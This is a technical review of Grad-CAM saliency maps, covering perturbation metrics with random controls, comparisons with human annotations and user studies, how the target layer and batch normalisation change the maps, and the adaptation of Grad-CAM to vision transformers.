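Grad-CAM was barely better than a random order when patches were blacked out, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. It was far better than random when attention masking was used instead, even though the network and heatmaps were the same. A researcher who used only black patches would therefore have concluded that Grad-CAM's maps were almost worthless.

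This is probably because the black patches disrupted the network so much that their position hardly mattered. In the random row, blacking out patches did far more damage than ignoring the same number of patches. The score with black patches was 0.355, close to the average of one third that a three-class network would get if its output no longer depended on the scan.

Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking for transformers. Ordinary convolutional networks have no equivalent, because their kernels need a value at every position. The column for the darkest value is more useful for these networks, and it suggests that a value within the scan's normal range can avoid much of the damage.

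They also stress that the ranking of methods changed with the mask. The evidence for this is weaker for the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, because they were within 0.01 of each other in every column and their confidence intervals overlapped. HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM throughout. This doesn't contradict the proof that HiResCAM is exact for a single linear layer, because that proof doesn't cover this network.

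In another comparison, the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, using the absolute values of the gradients. The deletion score under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from explaining one particular class. Some attention-based methods produce the same map for every class, so comparing them directly with ordinary Grad-CAM puts them at a disadvantage.

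The study covers one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a faithful map should describe a poor network as accurately as a good one. That is right in principle, but the masks could still have different effects in a more accurate network.

### Why a random control matters

Deletion and insertion are now routine checks in applied work. For example, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) uses them with a weight test to support its conclusion that a network's predictions depend on the signer's hand. But a deletion score means little by itself, because it depends on the network's confidence, the number of classes and how easily the network is disrupted.

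Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *BarkNet-Lite*, made Grad-CAM's scores interpretable by comparing them with scores from removing or restoring pixels in random order. Their network identifies 20 tree species from photographs of bark. On 200 test images, Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.298, compared with 0.342 for the random order, and its insertion score was 0.476, compared with 0.354. The maps therefore contain some information about which pixels matter. However, random removal does almost as well on deletion, so without the control a reader might mistake 0.298 for evidence of a highly faithful map.

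The deletion score also varied between images by ±0.154, more than three times Grad-CAM's average lead over random removal. With 200 images, that lead is probably not due to chance, but it is weak evidence about any single map. Ali and colleagues attribute the modest difference to bark's texture, which provides evidence all over the trunk. If so, even a perfect map couldn't beat random removal by much. In AgroVisNet, the network for plant diseases, Grad-CAM had no lead over random removal.

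Ali and colleagues also conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful on every measure than Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently. Grad-CAM's average drop was much lower, at 6.6% against 35.2%. Its deletion score was only slightly lower, at 0.298 against 0.306, and that difference is too small to mean much given the variation between images.

Random pixels are also an imperfect control for a smooth map, because removing them leaves scattered gaps, while following a Grad-CAM map removes connected areas, which damages the image in a different way. A Grad-CAM map from another photograph would be a better control, because it has a similar shape but no information about the image being tested.

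### How new variants claim improvements

Papers proposing new versions of Grad-CAM often cite better deletion and insertion scores as evidence of greater faithfulness. *FD-CAM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a typical example. Its method is based on the observation that many channels in a layer are nearly identical, so switching one off may hardly change the class score because the others still supply the same information. FD-CAM therefore switches off each channel together with the channels most similar to it and records the fall in the score. It also measures the score with only that group switched on, then averages the two results and combines the average with Grad-CAM's gradient weights.

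Li and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16 with 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The overall score is insertion minus deletion.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.5357 | 0.1117 | 0.4240 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.5464 | 0.1072 | 0.4392 |
| Group-CAM | 0.5397 | 0.0921 | 0.4476 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.5502 | 0.1013 | 0.4489 |
| FD-CAM | 0.5534 | 0.1001 | 0.4533 |

FD-CAM has the best insertion and overall scores, but Group-CAM, which also works by masking the image, does better on deletion. Li and colleagues report no random control and no measure of uncertainty. If scores varied between images as much as they did for BarkNet-Lite, the standard error of an average over 2,000 images would be about 0.003, which is larger than FD-CAM's 0.0012 lead over Ablation-CAM on deletion. Comparing the methods image by image can detect smaller differences than this standard error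 suggests, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

FD-CAM's lead also depends on subtracting a constant, 0.5, from every channel weight. Without the subtraction, its overall score falls to 0.4393, below Ablation-CAM's and almost the same as XGrad-CAM's. Li and colleagues chose the constant empirically and don't describe using a separate set of images to do so, so the choice may have favoured FD-CAM in the comparison.

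Like Grad-CAM, FD-CAM gives each channel a single weight for the whole image, and even a reliable gain on these metrics would not remove that limitation.

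## Comparison with human annotation and effects on users

Most people who use Grad-CAM judge a map by eye, checking whether it highlights the object they would have pointed to. It usually does, and the maps are easy to read. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) kept Grad-CAM for the user study in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, but dropped plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP after a pilot because those maps were too noisy to be useful.

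### Locating objects

The ImageNet localisation challenge requires a model to predict an object's class and a box around it, both of which must match human annotations. Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on this task using a standard VGG-16, which had learned to classify photographs but not to draw boxes. They kept the parts of each map with values of at least 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region.

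The table shows the percentage of images each method got wrong. In the top-5 version, a method predicts five classes, each with its own box. The last column, calculated from the top-1 figures, shows how often the box was right when the class was right.

| Method | Localisation error, top-1 | Localisation error, top-5 | Classification error, top-1 | Box right, given the right class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
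| Grad-CAM | 56.51 | 46.41 | 30.38 | 62.5 |
| CAM | 57.20 | 45.14 | 33.40 | 64.3 |
| Gradients at the pixels | 61.12 | 51.46 | 30.38 | 55.8 |
| c-MWP | 70.92 | 63.04 | 30.38 | 41.8 |

Grad-CAM had the lowest top-1 localisation error, slightly ahead of CAM. But CAM needs an altered network that classifies less accurately, and every misclassified image counts as a localisation error. When the predicted class was right, CAM's box was right slightly more often, and CAM also had a lower top-5 error. Grad-CAM's small top-1 lead therefore comes from leaving the original network unchanged, not from finding objects better, though this is still an advantage for anyone who wants to keep an existing classifier.

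### The doctor–nurse classifier

Grad-CAM can also help developers find faults in a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. The training images were the top 250 results for each job from an image search engine, and 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network did well on other images from the same search engine but less well on the test set, where it misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors.

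Rebalancing the training set raised accuracy from 82% to 90%, and in the researchers' example images the maps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

The pattern of mistakes supports the view that the network had relied on gender. The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence that the maps were faithful, because balanced training data would probably have helped whatever they showed. Counting the men and women in the training set would have revealed the same problem. The maps were useful as a hint about where to look, and a hint doesn't have to be exact as long as someone then checks it another way. It would be riskier to take the later maps, which highlighted white coats and stethoscopes, as proof that the network no longer used gender.

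### When a less faithful map scores better

Comparing a map with the object tests faithfulness only if the network used the object. *AttributionLab* describes the assumption that it did as confirmation bias, but still calls human judgement useful for debugging.

The problem appears in Grad-CAM's own design, because Selvaraju and colleagues justified the final ReLU by the much lower localisation error it gave. Two of the other changes they tried reduced the error further.

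In one, they replaced each gradient with its absolute value. If a channel has a value of 4 and a gradient of −2 in some cell, it counts against the class there, and its product is −8. With the absolute value, the product becomes +8, and evidence against the class looks like evidence for it. This clearly makes the map a worse account of the computation, but localisation error fell from 59.65% to 58.19%. (Both figures are higher than the 56.51% above because this experiment used one crop of each image instead of ten.)

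In the other, they computed the gradients with the guided backpropagation rule. The error fell to 59.14%, but the maps became less class-specific.

Selvaraju and colleagues adopted neither change. They observed that the maps made with absolute gradients looked a bit worse, and that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class of object. In such a photograph, a map can highlight the object even if it doesn't distinguish between classes.

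### Better overlap from a less accurate map

Draelos and Carin distinguish explaining a classifier from weakly supervised segmentation, the task of finding every pixel of an object using a classifier trained only on whole-image labels. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, an explanation should highlight the tracks, while a segmentation should highlight the train.

The two goals can conflict even when the network does use the object. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for training a segmentation network, and in one failed example the resulting segmentation covered two people's faces but not their clothes. They suggest that the maps highlighted only the faces because faces are the most distinctive part of a person. If so, the maps may have accurately reflected what the classifier used and still been unsuitable for segmentation.

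Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the map and the object divided by the combined area they cover. Suppose a single-channel feature map has six cells in a row, with the value 4 in the four cells that a sofa occupies and 0 elsewhere. A flattened head gives a weight of 1 to two of the sofa's cells and 0 to all the others. The score is 8 and comes entirely from those two cells.

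HiResCAM marks only the two cells that affect the score, so its IoU is 2/4 = 0.5. Grad-CAM averages the six weights to 1/3, so it marks all four sofa cells equally, including the two that had no effect on the score, and gets a perfect IoU of 1.

The same thing seems to happen in trained networks. For the altered ResNet-34, in which HiResCAM provably matches the final layer's computation and Grad-CAM doesn't, Draelos and Carin measured a mean IoU of 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. The gap was widest for sofas, at 36.3% against 28.3%. For the altered DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM's mean was only slightly higher, at 29.4% against 28.9%, and HiResCAM did better on nine of the 20 classes. To make the comparison fair, they chose the best brightness threshold separately for each method, class and network.

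They also showed 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet to crowd workers, who didn't know which method had produced which map. Five workers judged which map in each pair was more focused on the object. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers chose Grad-CAM's map more often than HiResCAM's. For sofas, 80% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM and 13% favoured HiResCAM. The workers also tended to find Grad-CAM's highlights bigger and rounder. A developer who chose between the two methods by eye would therefore usually pick Grad-CAM, even though it misrepresents the final layer.

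If we already know that a map is accurate, we can use its overlap with human annotations to learn about the network. Draelos and Carin took HiResCAM's fairly low IoU as a sign that their networks made some use of backgrounds and other objects. They may be right, but IoU would also be low if a network needed only part of an object or if the map's grid were coarse.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

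In medicine, experts often compare a heatmap with the part of the scan they would use themselves. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) measured this agreement for seven explanation methods in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. The comparison covered ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, in X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection.

Two radiologists outlined the findings to provide a reference. Three others outlined them independently, which shows how closely experts agree. The researchers converted each heatmap into an outline by applying a brightness threshold, then computed the outline's IoU with the reference. They also recorded how often the heatmap's brightest pixel fell inside the reference outline (the hit rate). The main comparison covers only X-rays in which the network had correctly detected the finding, so findings the network missed did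 not lower the heatmaps' scores.

Grad-CAM on a group of DenseNet-121 networks generally did best, but it still did much worse than the radiologists. Its average IoU was 26.6% lower than theirs in the July 2022 preprint and 24.0% lower in the published version. Its hit rate was 29.4% lower in the preprint.

The results varied by finding. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower than the radiologists', but for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56.1% higher. It was also higher for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

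Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that poor overlap could come from either the map or the network. For example, the networks detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, very well, with an AUROC of 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the maps had an IoU of only 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.357. The networks may have recognised a device from a short piece of it, or from something else that tends to appear in the same X-rays, in which case a faithful map would overlap poorly with an outline of the whole device. Or they may have used the device's full length, and Grad-CAM's grid was too coarse to trace a thin tube. Selvaraju and colleagues gave this second explanation when their segmentation missed thin bicycles in a photograph.

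Other results don't settle the question. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. A coarse grid could explain this, but so could a network that needs only one of several lesions to make its prediction. Overlap also tended to be higher when the network was more confident, possibly because a less confident one relies more on evidence outside the finding. DenseNet-121 normally has the CAM head, so averaging the gradients is an unlikely cause if the researchers kept that head and used the last convolutional layer.

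### Do the maps help people make decisions?

A map that doesn't match an expert's outline could still help people work with a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues tested Guided Grad-CAM, not Grad-CAM alone, in the original user studies, which are often cited as evidence for this. In one study, 43 crowd workers saw maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object and had to say which kind each map depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation.

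In the other, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 with maps from the less accurate AlexNet and rated which network seemed more reliable. Ratings ran from +2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable) to −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable). The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so most of the preference for VGG-16 was present without Grad-CAM. Both networks had classified every image correctly, so the study couldn't test whether the maps help people notice a mistake.

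Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) designed *HIVE* to test this with several explanation methods, including plain Grad-CAM. Each study recruited 50 participants online. In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its map and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw maps for four possible classes and picked the class they thought was correct. In a third task, they picked the class they thought the network had predicted. The researchers hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the maps.

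These are the results for Grad-CAM on bird species and on ImageNet photographs, in percent. Guessing would give 25% in the last two rows.

| Participants' answer | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | 72.4 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| Picked the correct class | 71.2 | 26.4 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| Picked the network's class | 69.2 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

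For the bird images, participants believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones, so the maps did little to help them notice mistakes. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but their study had no comparison group without maps, so the result doesn't show how much the maps increased people's trust.

The low figures in the second row aren't necessarily evidence that Grad-CAM is unfaithful. When a network is wrong, a faithful map shows its evidence for the wrong class, which may look convincing. For the misclassified birds, participants identified the network's prediction 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as chance. The maps therefore contained some information about the prediction, but this didn't help people find the right answer.

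Nguyen and colleagues included the missing comparison. Their participants saw a photograph with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some saw only this, while others also saw a Grad-CAM map or another aid. One aid was a salient-object map, in which a separate network marks whatever stands out in the photograph, without using the classifier. Another was three similar training images from the predicted class. At least 30 people tested each aid, on ImageNet photographs or photographs of dog breeds.

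| Shown in addition to label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Accuracy on dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Salient-object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar training images | 76.08 | 57.20 |

Grad-CAM made practically no difference to accuracy on ImageNet, where the similar images helped significantly more. On dog breeds, the similar images reduced accuracy. Accuracy on dogs was also lower with Grad-CAM than with no explanation, but that difference was not significant. In a smaller test with 11 AI experts, the similar images were again significantly more useful than Grad-CAM on ImageNet.

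These averages come from a deliberately difficult set of images. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of them, and half of those were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated results for ordinary ImageNet photographs by leaving out the adversarial images and weighting the rest by how common each kind is. A rule that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.55 was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw the confidence were right 84.79% of the time, and people who also saw a heatmap beat the rule by 6 to 8 percentage points.

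This is the study's most favourable result for heatmaps, but the salient-object map also produced the gain. A heatmap may therefore help by drawing attention to the main object, even if it does not explain the classifier. On ordinary photographs of dogs, people did worse than the simple rule whether or not they saw a heatmap.

Better agreement with human annotations didn't predict better decisions by users. Nguyen and colleagues found that three common localisation measures, including IoU, correlated poorly with how well people performed. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a Grad-CAM map located the object and how confident participants were in the prediction.

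The averaging of gradients also can't explain why Grad-CAM helped so little in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, because they used the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-34, where Grad-CAM divides the class score exactly among the cells. A person who knows which cells raised the score for "lorikeet" still can't tell from that whether the bird is a lorikeet.

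## How the chosen layer changes the map

Grad-CAM's target layer is normally the last convolutional one. With the same network, photograph and class, another layer can give a very different map.

Grad-CAM uses gradients to analyze the network from the target layer to the output. It does not analyze the earlier layers, because it enlarges the map by assigning each cell's value to the pixels beneath that cell. Choosing an earlier target layer therefore increases the share of the network that Grad-CAM analyzes.

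### Why the last convolutional layer is the default

Selvaraju and colleagues argued that later layers respond to more meaningful features, such as parts of objects, and that convolutional layers keep the image's layout, which fully connected layers lose. They therefore expected the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail.

Earlier layers have finer grids. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, the last layer of a standard network typically has 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, while an early layer may have 56 by 56 (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*). Each cell in an early layer also has a smaller receptive field, so its position indicates more precisely which pixels it depends on.

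Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight, which describes a shallow channel badly. A channel in the last layer might respond mainly to dogs' faces, so its activity usually counts for or against a class in the same way wherever it occurs. But a channel in an early layer might respond to every vertical edge in the photograph, whether it belongs to the cat, the dog or the fence behind them. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, give this as the reason Grad-CAM fails in shallow layers.

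Suppose a channel that detects edges has the value 3 in four cells, two on a cat and two on a dog. The gradient of the "cat" score is +2 in the cat's cells and −2 in the dog's. The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight, and the channel's evidence for the cat disappears from the map.

### What happens in shallower layers

Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for "tiger cat" at different layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, and found that localisation became progressively worse towards the input. *DeepMerge* (2020) similarly reports that, in a network with only three convolutional layers trained to recognise merging galaxies, the maps located the galaxies better the closer the layer was to the output. Both findings come from looking at example images.

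In a 200-layer ResNet, Grad-CAM maps from adjacent layers usually differed little, but they changed much more where the network reduced the size of its feature maps. Selvaraju and colleagues could locate the cat and the dog from any block in the last group of layers, but not from earlier groups, which have larger feature maps. They saw the same trend in ResNets with 18 and 50 layers. Skip connections probably explain the small differences within a group, since each block only adds a correction to the feature maps. The layers that shrink the feature maps interrupt this and produce a new set of channels.

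Qiu and colleagues measured the decline on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a VGG-16 with batch normalisation (a rescaling step explained below). To compute average drop, they kept the half of the pixels with the highest map values and blurred the rest. Because every map keeps the same number of pixels, maps with large bright areas have no advantage. The last column gives the share of the map's total value that falls inside a box around the object, measured on 500 photographs.

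| Target layer | Grid | Average drop (%, low is good) | Increase in confidence (%, high is good) | Insertion minus deletion (high is good) | Share inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth max pooling | 14 × 14 | 44.53 | 18.85 | 0.285 | 0.324 |
| Third max pooling | 28 × 28 | 72.89 | 5.10 | 0.109 | 0.316 |
| Second max pooling | 56 × 56 | 83.80 | 3.25 | 0.064 | 0.308 |

Average drop nearly doubled from the fourth pooling layer to the second, while the share inside the box hardly changed, so checking only the box share would have missed most of the decline.

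The table doesn't include the default layer, which comes after the fifth max pooling in this study. *Relevance-CAM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports it for the same architecture. Grad-CAM's average drop was 23.15% at the last pooling layer and 85.43% at the third. In a ResNet-50, which has four groups of layers, it was 23.13% at the end of the last group and 74.91% at the end of the second. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because Lee and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified correctly. Within each study, though, changing the layer made a much larger difference than switching between most CAM variants at the last layer.

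### LayerCAM and other repairs

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted maps that remain usable in shallow layers, so that they could combine the coarse location from a deep layer with the detail from a shallow one. LayerCAM gives every cell its own weight, which is the gradient in that cell if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$L^c_{\text{LayerCAM}}(i,j)=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\Big)A_{ij}^k\Big).$$

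In the example with the edge channel, LayerCAM gives the cat's cells 3 × 2 = 6 each and the dog's cells 0, which recovers the evidence that Grad-CAM averaged away. HiResCAM would give the cat's cells 6 and the dog's cells −6. The two methods differ more when several channels are active in one cell. If a second channel contributes −10 to one of the cat's cells, HiResCAM's total for that cell is −4, while LayerCAM's is still 6.

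In the tests by Qiu and colleagues, LayerCAM's average drop worsened from 24.25% at the fourth pooling layer to 27.32% at the third and 30.76% at the second, but remained far better than Grad-CAM's. Its insertion score also became somewhat worse at layers closer to the input, while its deletion score improved from 0.100 to 0.085. This fits the earlier finding that maps with scattered highlights tend to do well on deletion.

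These results also help explain why Grad-CAM does badly in shallow layers. Lee and colleagues blame shattered gradients, meaning that gradients become noisy and discontinuous as backpropagation carries them through many layers. Their method, Relevance-CAM, still gives each channel a single weight, but it computes the weights with layer-wise relevance propagation instead of gradients. This procedure passes the class score back one layer at a time and divides it among the values that produced it. In the shallower layer of ResNet-50, Relevance-CAM reduced the average drop from 74.91% to 39.02%, so better weights clearly helped there.

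In the third pooling layer of VGG-16, Relevance-CAM reduced the average drop only from 85.43% to 72.25%. Lee and colleagues conclude that VGG-16 doesn't extract much information about the class this early. But LayerCAM, which uses the same gradients as Grad-CAM, had an average drop of 27.32% at the same layer in tests by Qiu and colleagues, compared with 72.89% for Grad-CAM. The main problem in VGG-16 therefore seems to be averaging the gradients, rather than missing information or noisy gradients. The comparison is imperfect because LayerCAM also drops the negative gradients and the two studies used different photographs.

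FG-CAM, a method by Qiu and colleagues, avoids computing gradients in shallow layers. It multiplies each channel in the last layer by its ordinary Grad-CAM weight, but doesn't add up the channels yet. It then works back through the network, dividing each cell's value among the cells that fed into it, in proportion to their activation times the connecting weight. Connections with negative weights get nothing. For example, if a cell has the value 6 and received 2, 4 and −1 from three cells, those cells get 2, 4 and 0.

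With FG-CAM, the average drop stayed between 18.69% and 19.65% at all three layers. This stability is not very surprising, because FG-CAM redraws the last layer's explanation on a finer grid without measuring how the score depends on the shallow features. But since FG-CAM maps did well on the same grids, finer resolution alone doesn't explain the poor scores of shallow Grad-CAM maps.

### Before or after batch normalisation

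Even two neighbouring points in the network can give different maps. Many convolutional layers feed into batch normalisation, which puts the values of each channel on a standard scale. Once training is over, the scale is fixed, so the step multiplies every value in channel $k$ by one number, $g_k$, and adds another, $b_k$:

$$A'^{\,k}_{ij}=g_k A^k_{ij}+b_k .$$

The normalised channels contain the same information in the same places, so it may seem not to matter whether Grad-CAM uses $A$ or $A'$. Let $\alpha'_k$ be the Grad-CAM weight of channel $k$ after normalisation. Raising $A^k_{ij}$ by a small amount raises $A'^{\,k}_{ij}$ by $g_k$ times that amount, so the weight before normalisation is $g_k\alpha'_k$. Without the final ReLU, the two maps are

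$$M_{ij}=\sum_k g_k\alpha'_k A^k_{ij}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
M'_{ij}=\sum_k \alpha'_k\big(g_kA^k_{ij}+b_k\big)=M_{ij}+\sum_k\alpha'_k b_k .$$

The last sum doesn't depend on position, so normalisation shifts the whole map by a constant. This changes which cells fall below zero, and the final ReLU sets those cells to zero. Without the ReLU, the two maps would look identical if their colours were scaled from the lowest value to the highest.

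Suppose a map has four cells. The table shows their values and, in brackets, what the user sees after the ReLU and division by the largest value.

| Where the map comes from | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before normalisation | 5 (1) | 1 (0.2) | −2 (0) | −4 (0) |
| After, with a shift of +3 | 8 (1) | 4 (0.5) | 1 (0.125) | −1 (0) |
| After, with a shift of −6 | −1 (0) | −5 (0) | −8 (0) | −10 (0) |

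A shift of +3 raises the second cell from faint to half brightness and makes the third visible. A shift of −6 leaves the map blank. The network, the image and the class score are the same in all three rows.

If global average pooling and one linear layer came directly after the normalisation, the maps taken before and after it would both divide the score exactly, apart from a constant. Their baselines would differ, with a convolutional output of zero for the first map and a normalised value of zero for the second, so neither side of the normalisation is the correct one. The derivation holds for any head, because it uses only the relation between the two sets of channels. With HiResCAM, the shift is $\sum_k b_k$ times the gradient in each cell, so it can vary across the image unless the gradients are the same everywhere.

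Most networks apply a ReLU after the normalisation, and Selvaraju and colleagues took their feature maps after this ReLU. Using the values before it can cause a worse error. Suppose a channel has two cells with the values −3 and 4, and the gradient at the second cell is −1. The ReLU turns the −3 into 0, so the gradient at the first cell is 0. The average gradient is −0.5, and multiplying the cells by it gives +1.5 and −2. The only bright cell in the map is then the one that the ReLU set to zero. If the map uses the values after the ReLU, that cell stays dark because its value is 0.

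Max pooling creates another ambiguity. Selvaraju and colleagues used the 14 by 14 grid before VGG-16's last pooling step, while Lee and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues used the 7 by 7 grid after it. Within each 2 by 2 block, backpropagation sends the gradient only to the cell whose value the pooling keeps. Each channel's gradients therefore have the same total on both grids, and the Grad-CAM weights differ only by a factor of four, which rescaling removes. But the larger grid still contains the values that the pooling discarded. In a block whose maximum is 5, a cell with a value of 3 gets 60% of the maximum's brightness from that channel, even though changing the 3 slightly would not affect the score.

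### From grid cells to pixels

Averaging the gradients can put evidence in the wrong cell, and enlarging the grid can then draw it over the wrong pixels.

The receptive field of a cell in VGG-16's last convolutional layer is 196 pixels wide. Each 3 by 3 kernel extends the field by one cell on each side, and neighbouring cells in the last block are 16 pixels apart, so each of the block's three layers adds 32 pixels. The earlier layers add the other 100. In the enlarged map, each cell covers a patch of about 16 by 16 pixels, but the cell's value can depend on an area 150 times as large. For a cell near the centre, that is about three quarters of a 224-pixel photograph. In ResNet-50, receptive fields in the last convolutional layer are wider than the photograph.

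The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the step from the grid to the pixels "a huge leap of trust", but defends it on the grounds that convolutional networks preserve local information, so the map corresponds roughly to the image. This defence is reasonable up to a point, because a cell's receptive field is only the largest area that can affect it, and pixels near the centre usually matter more because they reach the cell by many more routes. But Grad-CAM does not measure how far from the cell the evidence in a particular photograph was.

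Suppose a shallow channel detects eyes, and its values in three neighbouring cells are 3, 0 and 3. A deeper channel detects faces by adding the values to the left and right of each cell, which gives 0, 6 and 0 (with zeros beyond the edges). The class score is the sum of the deeper channel, which is 6. A map from the deeper layer puts all the credit on the middle cell, the bridge of the nose, even though erasing the nose would not change the score. Multiplying the shallow values by their gradients gives 3, 0 and 3, which puts the credit on the eyes.

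The deeper map is accurate for its own layer but misleading as a map of the face. A shallower target layer reduces this problem. After VGG-16's second max pooling, each cell covers a patch 4 pixels wide and has a receptive field 16 pixels wide, which is only 16 times the patch's area. But Grad-CAM had its worst average drop at this layer, so the added spatial precision was of little use.

### Is disagreement between layers a fault?

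One view is that Grad-CAM has failed when maps from two layers disagree, because the network performed only one computation and users read either map as a claim about the same pixels. Lee and colleagues support this view with evidence that shallow layers often contain information about the class. Relevance-CAM could separate an elephant from a zebra in the first group of layers of a ResNet-50. A poor Grad-CAM map from such a layer could wrongly suggest that the network hadn't yet distinguished the animals.

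The other view is that the maps explain different things. One shows the location of the edges that raised the score, and another shows where the network detected a face. Eshghi and colleagues similarly say that CAM methods in general address related but different explanation problems, and they warn that higher resolution doesn't automatically make an explanation better. The example with the eyes supports this view, since the two maps disagree completely although both divide the score correctly.

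Some disagreement between layers is therefore legitimate, but it doesn't fully explain the poor results in shallow layers. On perturbation tests, which apply the same standard to every map, shallow Grad-CAM maps did very badly, while LayerCAM and FG-CAM maps from the same layers did much better. This suggests that most of the decline comes from Grad-CAM's weighting, and that a smaller difference between layers would remain even with a perfect method. Because the choice of layer affects the map, a comparison between two explanation methods should use the same layer for both, as the grid tests by Rao and colleagues did.

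Domeniconi and colleagues try to avoid choosing a single layer by combining several. Their method, RefineCAM, enlarges the maps from a shallow layer and all the deeper ones considered, then multiplies them pixel by pixel, so a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every map. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a score that combines a version of ROAD with rewards for small and stable maps. On ResNet-18, RefineCAM raised the score from 0.37 to 0.51 for shallow Grad-CAM++ maps and from 0.52 to 0.55 for LayerCAM maps. But on Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, it lowered the Grad-CAM++ score from 0.15 to 0.07.

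Multiplying values between 0 and 1 tends to shrink the bright area, so part of the improvement may come from the reward for small maps. Multiplication also works only if the layers place the evidence on the same pixels. In the example with the eyes, one map is zero wherever the other is not, so their product is blank before any smoothing. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that RefineCAM can't recover a region the original maps left out.

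### What a paper has to state

Eshghi and colleagues found that CAM papers often use different layers, input sizes, thresholds and post-processing, which makes their results hard to compare. They propose that every paper report a short list of settings, including the network and layer, the target, the normalisation of the map, any threshold and any outside source of information, such as a segmentation model. For Grad-CAM, someone who wants to reproduce a map needs at least these details:

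- the exact network and trained weights, with the size and preprocessing of the image
- the class, whether it was the predicted or the true one, and whether the gradient came from the score or the probability
- the exact point in the network, including whether it lies before or after batch normalisation, ReLU, pooling and the addition of a skip connection
- how the software combined the layers, if it used more than one
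- whether it applied the final ReLU, and how it enlarged and rescaled the map
- the largest value before rescaling, and any threshold used to draw an outline or a box

The description "the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50" doesn't meet the third requirement. The network batch-normalises that layer's output, adds the values from the skip connection and then applies a ReLU, so a map taken directly from the convolution leaves out what the skip connection contributes. Only the values after the last ReLU go straight into global average pooling, and the proof that Grad-CAM exactly divides the class score applies only to those values.

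## Vision transformers and comparisons across architectures

A poor choice of target layer makes a Grad-CAM map less reliable in a convolutional network, but in many vision transformers one obvious choice leaves the map empty.

### Patches, tokens and attention

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. ViT-B/16, a common version, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 14 by 14 patches, so it has 196 patch tokens with 768 numbers each. Many ViTs add a class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image, and the head computes the class scores from this token alone.

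The tokens then pass through a series of blocks, 12 of them in ViT-B/16. Each block begins with an attention step, in which every token collects information from all the tokens. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each token. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one. Token $i$ receives the weighted average

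$$o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is the value computed from token $j$. A skip connection adds this average to what the token already contained. The rest of the block processes each token separately, so attention is the only step in which tokens exchange information. A block usually runs several attention calculations in parallel, called attention heads, which are unrelated to the head that produces the class scores.

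### Putting the tokens back in a grid

To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, researchers usually discard the class token and arrange the patch tokens in a grid that matches the positions of the patches in the image. For ViT-B/16, this gives a 14 by 14 grid with 768 channels, and the original formula applies unchanged. Other adaptations use the attention weights as feature maps.

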